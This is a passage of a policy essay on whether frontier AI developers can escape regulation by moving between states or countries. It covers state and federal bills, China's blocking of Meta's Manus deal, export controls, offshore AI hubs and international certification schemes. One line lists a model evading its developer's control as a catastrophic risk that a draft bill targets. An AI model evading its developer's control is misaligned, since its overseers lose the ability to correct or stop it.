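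The laws have become more alike. New York originally set penalties of $10 million and $30 million, then reduced them to bring the RAISE Act closer to SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a common model of regulation among the states. Developers therefore have little reason to prefer one of the three states to another.

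### Filing is not licensing

The New York and Illinois laws bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. This provision reads like a licensing rule. New York has already opened registration, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

The statement lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts. Neither law lets officials reject a developer because its model is dangerous. Under the definitions used for the other cases, this is registration, and none of the three states requires a licence.

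The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus whatever the developer owes towards the regulator's costs. Over a year, the daily penalty would total $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company in the "large" group.

### Why a new headquarters changes little

The RAISE Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Deploying a model means making it available to someone else. If a company closed its Manhattan office and moved to Miami but still sold New Yorkers access to its model, the Act would still cover the model. The saving, S, in the decision rule would then be zero.

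The word "operating" extends the Act's reach further. If a Chinese developer published a frontier model's weights and a New York company ran them on a server in Manhattan, the Act would appear to cover that model too, although the state's attorney general might have trouble collecting a penalty from a developer in China.

Moving could make a difference for a model that a company uses only internally. If the company trains it in Texas and only staff in Texas use it, nobody is developing, deploying or operating that model in New York, even if the company sells other models there. To use this gap, the company would have to move its researchers as well as its registered office, and keep colleagues in New York from using the model. That would be a serious burden for most developers, but the most capable models are often unreleased.

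California's law has no clause on where it applies. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A court would probably require some link with the state, because Californian courts presume that the state's laws do not apply outside it, much as Lord Campbell did with the Marriage Act 1753. Even so, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that New York's clause may help the state answer legal challenges.

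### Limits in the US Constitution

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states. Courts can also strike down a state law if its burden on interstate trade clearly outweighs its local benefits.

In the leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from farms that kept breeding pigs in cramped pens. Nearly all the pork eaten in California came from other states, so farmers in Iowa and elsewhere had to change their barns or give up Californian customers. The Court rejected the argument that a state may not regulate sales in a way that changes how people in other states do business.

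If California can set conditions on pork from Iowa, it can probably also set them on a model trained in Texas and sold in Los Angeles. The argument is much weaker for a model with no link to the state. A state court also needs authority over the company, which usually means that the company has an office or has sought customers in the state.

Free speech protections may be a greater obstacle for laws that mainly require publication. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated certain kinds of content, because those parts probably violated the First Amendment by compelling speech. A developer could challenge the AI laws on the same grounds, but they have a better chance of surviving because a report on tests for biological weapons is more factual than an account of what a company regards as hate speech.

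In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The order did not itself cancel any state law, which only Congress or a court can do.

### Threats to leave California

Technology companies made their best-known threats to leave over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a stricter version of SB 53. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, and required them to be able to shut a model down.

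In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener replied that it covered companies doing business in California wherever they were based, and that the industry had made the same prediction about the state's privacy law and been wrong.

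Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also opposed the bill, warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. A company could not have avoided the bill's requirements by incorporating elsewhere. It might have avoided them by withholding a model from California, but it would have given up a state with about a seventh of the American economy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the talk of moving headquarters as theatre and a negotiating tactic.

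Elon Musk announced that summer that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X from California to Texas. His stated reason was a law on what schools tell parents about their children's gender identity. He supported SB 1047.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, so nobody found out whether AI developers would have left the state because of it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. No leading developer is known to have left California because of SB 53.

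This is weak evidence against the fear that developers will leave, because SB 53 is easy to comply with. Its preamble says that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The law has also been in force for only eleven months. A ban on releasing certain models would be a much better test, since S would then be large.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as a last resort if the state blocked the company's plan to restructure. OpenAI denied that it intended to leave. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, and a non-profit controlled OpenAI, so the company's location mattered more in this case than it does under SB 53. When the attorney general let the restructuring go ahead that October, he said he had obtained OpenAI's commitment to stay.

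### A common minimum or pre-emption

One of Congress's three main options is to set a minimum federal standard and let states go further. A developer that avoided California's law would then still have to meet the federal standard.

Congress could instead pre-empt (override) state laws and replace them with one federal rule, which developers could not avoid by moving to another state. Or it could pre-empt them without a replacement, leaving no state rules to avoid. All three options would reduce the incentive to move between states, but they would protect the public to very different degrees.

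The states have prepared for a federal law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act allow officials to accept compliance with a federal rule on incident reporting if that rule is at least as strict as the state's own. Illinois also requires the federal rule to include equivalent independent audits. These laws set conditions on recognizing federal compliance, whereas English courts accepted a Scottish wedding however little Scots law had required of the couple.

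Congress first tried to pre-empt state AI laws without setting federal rules to replace them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) but failed.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had led the effort to remove the ten-year ban, released her own draft bill in March 2026 that would override some state laws in favour of a national standard. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that House Democrats introduced a rival bill on the same day to protect the states' right to legislate.

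### The FRONTIER Act

The main frontier AI bill before Congress began in June 2026 as part of a much larger draft by California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. The draft would have stopped states from regulating AI model development for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far, but said Congress should not pass it without narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

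After seven weeks of consultation, the sponsors narrowed the pre-emption and introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. The bill covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a model above the states' compute threshold, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A developer therefore could not avoid the bill's requirements by moving to another state.

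The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want one national standard to replace what one of them, the Californian Democrat Scott Peters, calls a "fifty-state patchwork". Another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, called the bill imperfect and only a first step (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, supports the bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, also supports it and called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date, though he wants further changes (Capitol Releases).

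The bill would still replace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Whether that is a good exchange depends partly on what those states would otherwise have done next. A federal audit goes beyond what California or New York now requires, but a state wanting to respond to a new danger would have to persuade Congress first.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A power to block a release is closer to licensing than anything in the three state laws, and would give a developer more reason to consider leaving the country.

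### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It too would override the three state laws. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale the state laws call catastrophic. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

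The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's opinion or the evaluators'. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He also thought the draft would make models harder to block than they are now, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending them over catastrophic risk.

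In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) considers the draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, though better on companies' security and the risks of automating AI research. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that they would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The "priests" of Gretna competed for couples in much the same way, but developers would not have to travel as the couples did.

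Anthropic has been the draft's main defender. A spokesperson said that it contained sensible policies that the company had advocated since June. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, that the draft did not include everything the company wanted from Congress. Cimino also admitted that the wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

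In early December 2026, none of these proposals is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act is still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences between states to continue but thinks the election could bring a federal standard. The New York and Illinois laws will take effect two days before the new Congress meets.

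### Parliament's unused power and Congress's

For a century after the failed bill of 1755, Parliament did not use its power over Scots marriage law against the Gretna trade. The Scots had 45 of the 558 seats in the House of Commons after the Union, too few to win a vote alone, but their attachment to their own law discouraged reformers until Lord Brougham limited his bill to visitors. American states also defend their own laws, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act made a similar concession when they narrowed its pre-emption of state law.

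Reformers asked Parliament to tighten marriage law in Scotland, the looser territory, whereas developers and their allies mostly ask Congress to remove or replace the laws of the stricter states. The closest British equivalent would have been a campaign by English couples to repeal the Marriage Act 1753.

Inaction by Parliament and by Congress also has opposite effects. While Parliament did nothing, any English couple who could reach the border could marry under Scotland's looser rule. A developer who wants customers in every US state has to meet the strictest state's rule on each point for as long as Congress does not act. That will mean reporting incidents within 72 hours under New York's and Illinois's laws and, from 2028, undergoing the annual audit Illinois requires.

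## Moving the company, and countries that offer exemptions

A developer that moves from California to Texas remains under the same federal government, but a move to another country could change much more, including which government can inspect the company or stop its sale. The best-documented attempt is by Manus, an AI company that left China for Singapore in 2025.

### Manus leaves China

Manus makes an agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks such as market research or coding with little supervision. Engineers at a Beijing company founded in 2022 built the early version, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a Chinese disputes lawyer's account of the affair. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect, was founded in about 2023. After Manus launched in March 2025, the American investor Benchmark led a $75 million funding round. That summer the company moved its headquarters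 and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore. By December it had 105 employees across Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

Other Chinese start-ups had done much the same. Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that an offshore structure gives them access to foreign capital and looser rules on exports, data and investment. That access is S in the decision rule.

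On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta, for a reported $2 billion to $2.5 billion. An American company was buying a Singaporean one, so neither appeared to need China's permission. Ten days later the Chinese commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exports, technology transfer and overseas investment, according to China Daily.

In March the authorities called two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that they could no longer leave the country. Chambers, relying on the *Wall Street Journal*, describes this as guidance and not a formal ban, though the distinction may make little practical difference to a founder who is already in Beijing. The commerce ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

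### The order of April 2026

On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, issued a one-line decision to "prohibit foreign investment in Manus in accordance with laws and regulations" (translation from Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). The parties had to withdraw from the deal. The decision gave no reasons, and Chinese law allows no appeal.

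The agency acted under China's rules for reviewing foreign investment on national security grounds, in force since 2021. It had never before used them to undo a completed deal, according to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a memorandum by the law firm O'Melveny. O'Melveny says the authorities probably preferred these rules because export controls and data rules would not have let them reverse a change of ownership. Competition law might have, but the regulator would have had to gather evidence of harm to competition and publish its reasoning.

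The rules cover direct and "indirect" investment in China, and the word "indirect" is probably why they could be applied to a sale in Singapore. The order also referred to the Manus "project" and named no company. Chambers infers that the agency looked past the Singaporean company to the research done in Beijing, the team that had moved, and the founder's 28 per cent stake in the original Beijing firm. Zhou calls this principle substance over form. The agency published no reasoning, so both are inferring it, and nobody can say how much connection with China is enough for the rules to apply.

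Although Manus had moved its headquarters and staff and closed its Chinese operations, the authorities still treated it as Chinese. On this reading, a company with Chinese origins has a harder time changing its legal home than an English seventeen-year-old who settles in Scotland.

The United States has also looked beyond where a company is registered. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, is a Cayman Islands company, but Congress treated it as Chinese and in 2024 required it to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the American market. According to Chambers, ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20 per cent in the joint venture that took over in January 2026. China's demand that everyone return to their earlier positions was harder to carry out because Meta had already absorbed the staff and systems.

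### What became of Manus

By June, Manus had been cut off from Meta's data systems, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). Earlier investors Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG bought Manus back for $2 billion, and its founders resumed control on 1 September (Caixin, *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵*, 2026). Benchmark was not expected to join the buyback, according to *136亿！曝腾讯牵头赎回Manus* (毕, 2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report.

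In October Manus raised more than $500 million from investors led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) adds that the company had been considering a joint venture incorporated in China to prepare for a Hong Kong stock market listing. It will not begin that process before 2027.

China blocked the sale of Manus but not its move to Singapore. The company had been there for months before anyone in Beijing objected, and the *Financial Times* reported that it would stay after the buyback. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, published an article titled *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI companies going abroad*, which is probably close to the official view. A founder who wants foreign customers can still move to Singapore, but has good reason to doubt that a sale of the company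 to an American technology giant would survive.

The order worked because China still had power over people the deal depended on. The founders had gone to Beijing when called, and Chinese investors were ready to buy. Meta also earned about a tenth of its 2024 revenue from customers in China, mostly advertisers trying to reach people abroad, though it has not said that this influenced it. The order would have been harder to enforce against a company whose founders and investors had all left China for good.

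Soon after the sale, Gong (2026) concluded in *The Double-edged Sword of China’s Export Control Application in Southeast Asia* that the region was no longer a low-risk "buffer zone" for Chinese technology firms.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣 2026), a Chinese magazine article, treats the Manus affair as an important cause. Manus had come under the investment review after the sale, whereas the draft would require a company to get permission before transferring a restricted technology to foreign owners, licensing it for use abroad or letting a foreign party take control.

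The draft would restrict the core technology of a large model if the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations (the same as California's threshold), has at least two trillion parameters (roughly, the number of weights), or ranks among the world's ten most capable. Agents have separate tests, such as whether they can break a task into at least 20 steps with a specified accuracy. The draft would completely ban models trained on what China classes as core national data.

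Companies could still sell access over the internet, which EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) distinguishes from transferring technology. A Chinese developer could therefore answer requests from Jakarta on servers in Shanghai without a licence. It would need a licence to install an unreleased restricted model on servers in Jakarta, as a company planning to leave China would have to do. Chinese developers who run their models in South-East Asia would then need permission from Beijing as well as chips that American rules allow them to use.

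Technology that is already public is exempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, ranks in the top ten, but anyone can download its weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is over the size limit and closed, so it would need a licence. A developer could in principle publish its weights and then leave, but this would give its competitors the model it wanted to take with it.

The list is not yet final. In the meantime, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

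### Could an American developer leave?

The United States has no rule designed to keep AI companies in the country. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that the country doesn't need one. To escape American influence, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, and the president could block most of that without asking Congress.

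Moving a controlled chip out of the country is an export even if the owner stays the same, so export controls apply. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets the president block transactions and freeze assets in which foreigners have an interest once he has declared an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Breaking either set of rules can lead to prison.

A company also could not leave secretly. Redwood Research points out that smugglers move chips in batches of a few thousand, whereas a frontier developer would have to move millions of chips, along with hundreds or thousands of employees who would all have to keep quiet.

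The company would struggle to start again abroad if it abandoned its American assets. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States, according to the essay. Chip manufacturers would refuse to supply the company if supplying it meant losing American equipment and software. Every major international bank does business in the United States and would have to avoid the company, so even paying salaries would be difficult.

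Redwood Research expects the government to use these powers even against a company moving to an allied country, because both political parties regard leadership in AI as a matter of national security. If this is right, legislators can ignore companies' threats to leave the country.

Two precedents support the argument. In April 2016 the US Treasury changed its tax rules to discourage American companies from moving their legal headquarters abroad through mergers. Two days later Pfizer abandoned a $160 billion merger that would have made it an Irish company. The export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 show that the government can quickly restrict model weights as well as chips.

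### Where the argument is weakest

The emergency powers are less certain than the export controls. They require a foreign threat, and a company from San Francisco may not qualify as one. They also exclude "informational materials", and a federal judge relied on that exception in 2020 to block President Trump's ban on new TikTok downloads. A departing developer would surely argue that weights are information. A 2026 ruling against the president's tariffs also limited the Act that grants these powers, though Redwood Research argues that an outright prohibition differs from a tariff, which is a tax.

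Gradual growth abroad is a more serious problem. Suppose a developer has a million chips in the United States, doubles its total every year and puts all the new ones in Norway and Japan. After two years it has four million chips, three-quarters of them abroad, without having moved any out of the United States. No general limit has prevented this since the repeal of the rule that made large American cloud companies keep at least half their AI computing power at home. Redwood Research expects a backlash against slow departures too, but its case for swift action relies heavily on the shock of a sudden one. It also acknowledges that it found no good estimates of where each frontier company's computing power is.

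Such a company would still be subject to American power because it would depend on American chips and banks, but it might escape a particular American law. If Congress required a licence for large training runs on American soil, a developer could train in Norway through a subsidiary and keep its headquarters, bank accounts and investors in California. Redwood Research asks whether a company can become fully independent of the United States. It probably cannot, but jurisdictional arbitrage requires much less than independence, just as the English couples who married at Gretna did not have to leave England for good and went home the next day.

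The argument also depends on the president objecting to developers training abroad. All these powers are discretionary, and a president who disliked a licensing law passed by Congress might choose not to use them. The government could have stopped Chinese companies from renting chips in South-East Asia long before it did.

Larger companies face greater obstacles to moving. Redwood Research accepts that individuals could probably leave with their own money. But researchers who resign and found a company in another country take no chips with them, and they would need years of growth before their models crossed any compute threshold.

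### Foreign law on Saudi soil

A developer that is free to move needs somewhere to go. In April 2025 the Saudi regulator for communications and technology published a draft Global AI Hub Law, under which foreign law would govern certain data centres in Saudi Arabia. The draft has three kinds of hub:

- A private hub is for the exclusive use of a foreign government, under a treaty-like agreement that also gives it privileges and immunities.
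- An extended hub belongs to a commercial operator, but the law of the foreign country that has made the agreement applies inside it.
- In a virtual hub, a Saudi provider hosts customers' data under the law of a foreign state on an approved list, and Saudi courts help to carry out that state's court orders.

The consultation closed in May 2025, and the law was still a draft at the end of that year. Its progress since then is unclear.

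The idea builds on the data embassy. Estonia keeps copies of essential government records in a data centre in Luxembourg, and under a 2017 agreement Luxembourg's officials need Estonia's consent to enter the part of the building that holds them. Bahrain went further in 2018 with a law that puts foreign customers' data in its data centres under the law of each customer's own country.

These arrangements are nearly the reverse of Gretna, since a British ministry that used a Saudi hub would want British law to apply there. The offer is aimed at governments and companies that need computing power but fear that a foreign court or police force might seize their data.

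The draft could still leave a gap. British copyright law covers copies made in Britain. If Saudi Arabia declared that British law governed a hub in Riyadh, a court might find that the British statute, by its own terms, did not apply to copies made there. Neither country's law would then cover those copies. The outcome would depend largely on the wording of the final law and of each agreement. A customer might also try to choose the approved state with the weakest AI rules, although the Saudi government would control the list of approved states.

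### Who is offering an exemption from safety rules?

Countries that compete for AI companies mostly offer something other than freedom from safety rules.

| What the host offers | Example | Relief from AI safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's own law | Saudi draft law; Bahrain | Not intended, but gaps are possible |
| Protection from search and seizure | Estonia's records in Luxembourg | None |
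| Cheap power, land and capital | Gulf states; Norway | None |
| Freedom to copy works for training | Japan; Singapore | None; the exceptions concern copyright |
| A choice of regulator | Próspera, a private zone in Honduras | Possible in principle |

Próspera, a zone in Honduras, comes closest to selling exemptions. Companies there can choose the regulations of one of several foreign countries or propose their own. The zone is known for experimental medical treatments, not frontier AI. In 2024 the Honduran Supreme Court declared such zones unconstitutional.

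No government is known to have promised frontier AI developers an exemption from safety rules, partly because few countries have such rules. Scotland did not advertise its exemption in 1754 either. It kept its existing marriage law, and innkeepers built up the trade in marriages.

Cheap power attracts far more investment than any of the legal offers, and it usually comes with conditions set by other countries. When the American government approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to the Saudi company Humain in November 2025, it attached security and reporting requirements. A company that builds in Riyadh for the electricity may therefore face more American scrutiny of its customers than it would in Texas.

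### Data centres in orbit

In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100. Larger data centres in orbit could have plentiful solar power, but they would still be subject to national law. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction over it, and states must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space.

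Satellite owners have less choice than shipowners about where to register, because only a launching state may register a satellite. A launching state is one that launches the satellite or procures its launch, or whose territory or facilities the launch uses. If two states qualify, they can agree which will register it, so a small country could conceivably become a flag of convenience with a larger one's help. Redwood Research notes that a data centre in space would still need chips from the same supply chain as one on Earth.

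### Token sales after an American crackdown

No study has measured how many AI developers move when rules tighten. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (Sharma, Bhatt and Giri, 2026) examines initial coin offerings, a business that can move more easily, in which start-ups raise money by selling digital tokens over the internet. In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission published a report concluding that one project's tokens were securities, which meant that many others probably were too.

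Sharma and colleagues counted offerings in eight regions of the world in each of the 96 months from January 2014 to December 2021. They then estimated

Y = region effect + month effect + β × (Europe after July 2017) + error,

where Y is the number of offerings in a region in a month. The region effect allows for lasting differences between regions, and the month effect removes the worldwide boom and crash. β measures how much more Europe gained than the other regions did.

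The estimate of β was 13.88 additional offerings a month, compared with a European average of 2.6 before the report. The standard error was 6.63, so plausible values range from about 1 to 27. Without Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Estonia, Malta, Cyprus and Gibraltar, where the token business was concentrated, the estimate fell to 5.66.

The main figure makes the move look larger than it was. Europe's share of offerings rose from 43 per cent (109 of 254) before the report to 50 per cent (1,008 of 2,022) afterwards. If every region had grown at the same rate, Europe would still have gained far more offerings than a typical region because it started larger. On the study's totals, equal growth would give a β of about 10.9. Europe ended up with roughly 140 more offerings than it would have had at its earlier share, which is between two and three a month over four and a half years.

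Offerings grew faster in Europe, about sevenfold compared with fivefold elsewhere, and the result held when Sharma and colleagues used models based on proportional growth. But when they tested North America in Europe's place, they found a small relative increase there too, of about 1.3 offerings a month. This is hard to reconcile with a large move out of the United States. They caution against strong causal conclusions because other things changed in 2017 and a project's recorded location may be only its legal address.

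Token sellers needed a website, a company and some lawyers, so C was very low. A frontier developer needs data centres and a large staff. If a business that was so easy to move shifted only seven percentage points of its world total to Europe, AI developers would probably relocate even less in response to a similar change. An outright ban might have a stronger effect than the American report, which clarified an existing law and left sellers free to comply with it.

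### Is competition between jurisdictions good?

The economist Charles Tiebout gave the classic argument for competition between governments in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). If people can move freely between communities with different taxes and services, they will choose the ones that suit them, and communities that serve people badly will lose residents. Similarly, a government that demanded useless paperwork would lose AI companies to one that achieved the same safety at lower cost. Countries would also be testing different rules, and could copy what worked elsewhere.

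Some token sellers that relocated may have wanted clearer rules rather than weaker ones, in which case a regulator could attract them by answering their questions. The Swiss regulator sorted tokens into types and told individual projects how it would treat them, while American sellers had to guess how a court would apply a general test.

Tiebout's model describes frontier AI poorly because it assumes that what one community does has no effect on its neighbours. If a country attracts a developer by asking no questions about biological weapons, it collects the rent and taxes, but the victims of an attack could live anywhere. Sharma and colleagues make a milder version of this point about tokens, warning that a country acting alone may "change the location of risk without reducing it".

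American lawyers have argued over a similar problem for fifty years, because many large companies incorporate in Delaware regardless of where they do business. In 1974 the law professor William Cary described the states' competition for incorporations as a race for the bottom, in which Delaware pleased managers at the expense of shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company if its state of incorporation let managers cheat them, so managers had reason to choose a state whose laws protected investors.

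Winter's reply works only if the injured party can set a price. Shareholders can sell, and a business that buys access to a model can insist on evidence that it is reliable. Someone who might die in an epidemic has no contract with the developer and nothing to sell. Competition is therefore easier to defend for rules about customer protection or paperwork than for rules about catastrophic risk.

Fear of losing companies can also weaken a law before any company moves. The British business secretary could argue against an AI law without an example of a laboratory that had left. Redwood Research's conclusion would help a legislator in Washington resist such pressure, but it is of little use to one in London, because the leading developers are not British and can stay away without moving anything.

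Still, a government that can stop companies from leaving can also mistreat them. Redwood Research imagines developers wanting to leave because of democratic backsliding, misuse of government power, or safety rules. Export controls and frozen bank accounts would stop them whatever their reason.

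## Proposals to stop AI havens from forming

A country that regulates AI on its own has to guess how companies will respond, and the companies have to guess how hard it will try to enforce its rules. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model this as a game in which the government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade. If some evade, the regulator either steps up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad, or tolerates the evasion. A company that faces enforcement can still leave the market.

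In a hypothetical version of the game, a country called Norvia requires an independent safety test before anyone sells a frontier model to its residents. Two developers each earn $50 million a year there. The test costs $8 million a year, so a developer that complies keeps $42 million. A developer that skips the test and sells through a foreign reseller pays only $2 million and keeps $48 million if the regulator does nothing. If the regulator acts, the developer must also pay a $20 million fine and the cost of the test, which leaves $20 million.

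Each untested model does $12 million of harm in Norvia. Enforcement costs the regulator $5 million against the first developer, which has an office in the capital, and $15 million against the second, whose staff and servers are all abroad. The regulator will therefore pursue the first and leave the second alone. Both developers can predict this, so the first complies and the second evades. The first has a reason to close its office, unless the office is worth more than the $6 million a year it would save by evading.

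Different figures lead to the model's other outcomes.

| Situation in Norvia | What the developers do | Outcome in the model |
|---|---|---|
| No law | Both sell untested models | No local regulation |
| Original figures | One complies, one evades | Partial evasion |
| Neighbours help, so enforcement costs $5 million against either | Both comply | Compliance and local adaptation |
| The same, but the test costs $60 million | Both leave | Market withdrawal |

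If each model is worth $30 million a year to Norvia's residents, they lose more from its withdrawal than from the harm it does. A government that expects a withdrawal may therefore decide not to regulate.

### From one country to many

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. Companies will use any gaps that countries leave between their laws, but if every country closes the gaps by extending its own law, companies face many conflicting rules.

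The model has four possible global results. Countries may keep different rules and tolerate some evasion, as Norvia does with its second developer. They may harmonise their rules, because if ten countries each demanded a different $8 million test, a developer would pay $80 million and have good reason to lobby for a single test that all ten accepted. One large market may set the standard for everyone, as the EU did when its rule on charging sockets led Apple to adopt USB-C worldwide. Norvia could then accept the EU's test results at almost no extra cost to developers. The last result is fragmentation, in which countries insist on their own systems whatever the expense, and companies have to build a separate product for each country or leave.

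Lancieri and colleagues predicted in 2025 that countries would assert their independence over areas such as computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperate where it benefited them. They thought it unlikely that countries would reach a global agreement or all adopt the EU's rules in the short to medium term. Events since then have mostly fit these predictions. In the autumn of 2026, the United States tightened its control of rented chips and China proposed export controls on its own AI technology, while Illinois and New York adopted nearly the same definitions as California.

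The EU's rules apply to foreign developers that enter its market. Some scholars see this as an attempt to end regulatory arbitrage, but *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that opportunities for it remain.

Norvia's regulator counted only the harm done in Norvia, although the victims of a dangerous model could live anywhere. Other countries would need to change what Norvia gains from lax regulation.

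### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would qualify if it had adopted minimum standards and could enforce them. The proposal borrows from the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and from similar bodies that regulate shipping and combat money laundering.

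National regulators would inspect developers and data centres, and the organization would inspect the regulators. It would inspect a company only if the company's government asked, an option that would spare small countries the expense of building their own technical agencies. The United States and China would probably keep foreign inspectors out of their laboratories, because an inspector who learned how a leading model worked could pass the secret to a rival.

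Trager and colleagues sketch one possible standard, under which countries would license the development and release of models above a compute threshold, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not serve unlicensed developers. The example threshold for models is 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's. Training on 760 H100 chips would reach the lower threshold in about six weeks. Trager and colleagues expect it to change over time. Neither the United States nor Britain licenses training, so neither would meet this version of the standard today.

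Members would not import products whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and they could refuse to export chips and other inputs to those countries. Under the proposed import standard, any AI involved in developing a product would have to come from a certified country. The standard would therefore apply to programs written abroad with an unreleased model, which the EU AI Act does not cover.

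A member that failed to apply these bans could lose its own certificate. Agreements usually depend on governments choosing to punish violators, and each government would rather leave that to another. This rule would make enforcement the default, and members could avoid it only by acting together. But if one large market left, others might follow.

### Would Norvia join?

Suppose Norvia earns $10 million a year by renting data centres to developers who want to avoid licensing, and meeting the standards would cost it another $2 million. Joining would then cost it $12 million in total. If every other country blocked its AI exports and stopped supplying it with chips, it would lose $40 million. Norvia should therefore join once the members account for more than 30 per cent of that trade, because being cut off by them would cost it more than $12 million.

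A club that included the United States and the EU would probably affect Norvia, but a club of three small countries would not. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest starting with a few major states and relying on their trade policies to draw in the rest.

Under the import ban, members would refuse to recognise what the haven had produced, much as England refused to recognise Scottish divorces. But the ban is meant to make the haven change its own law. England never made Scotland's trade depend on Scottish marriage law, and could not have done so after the Union of 1707.

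### Objections to certification

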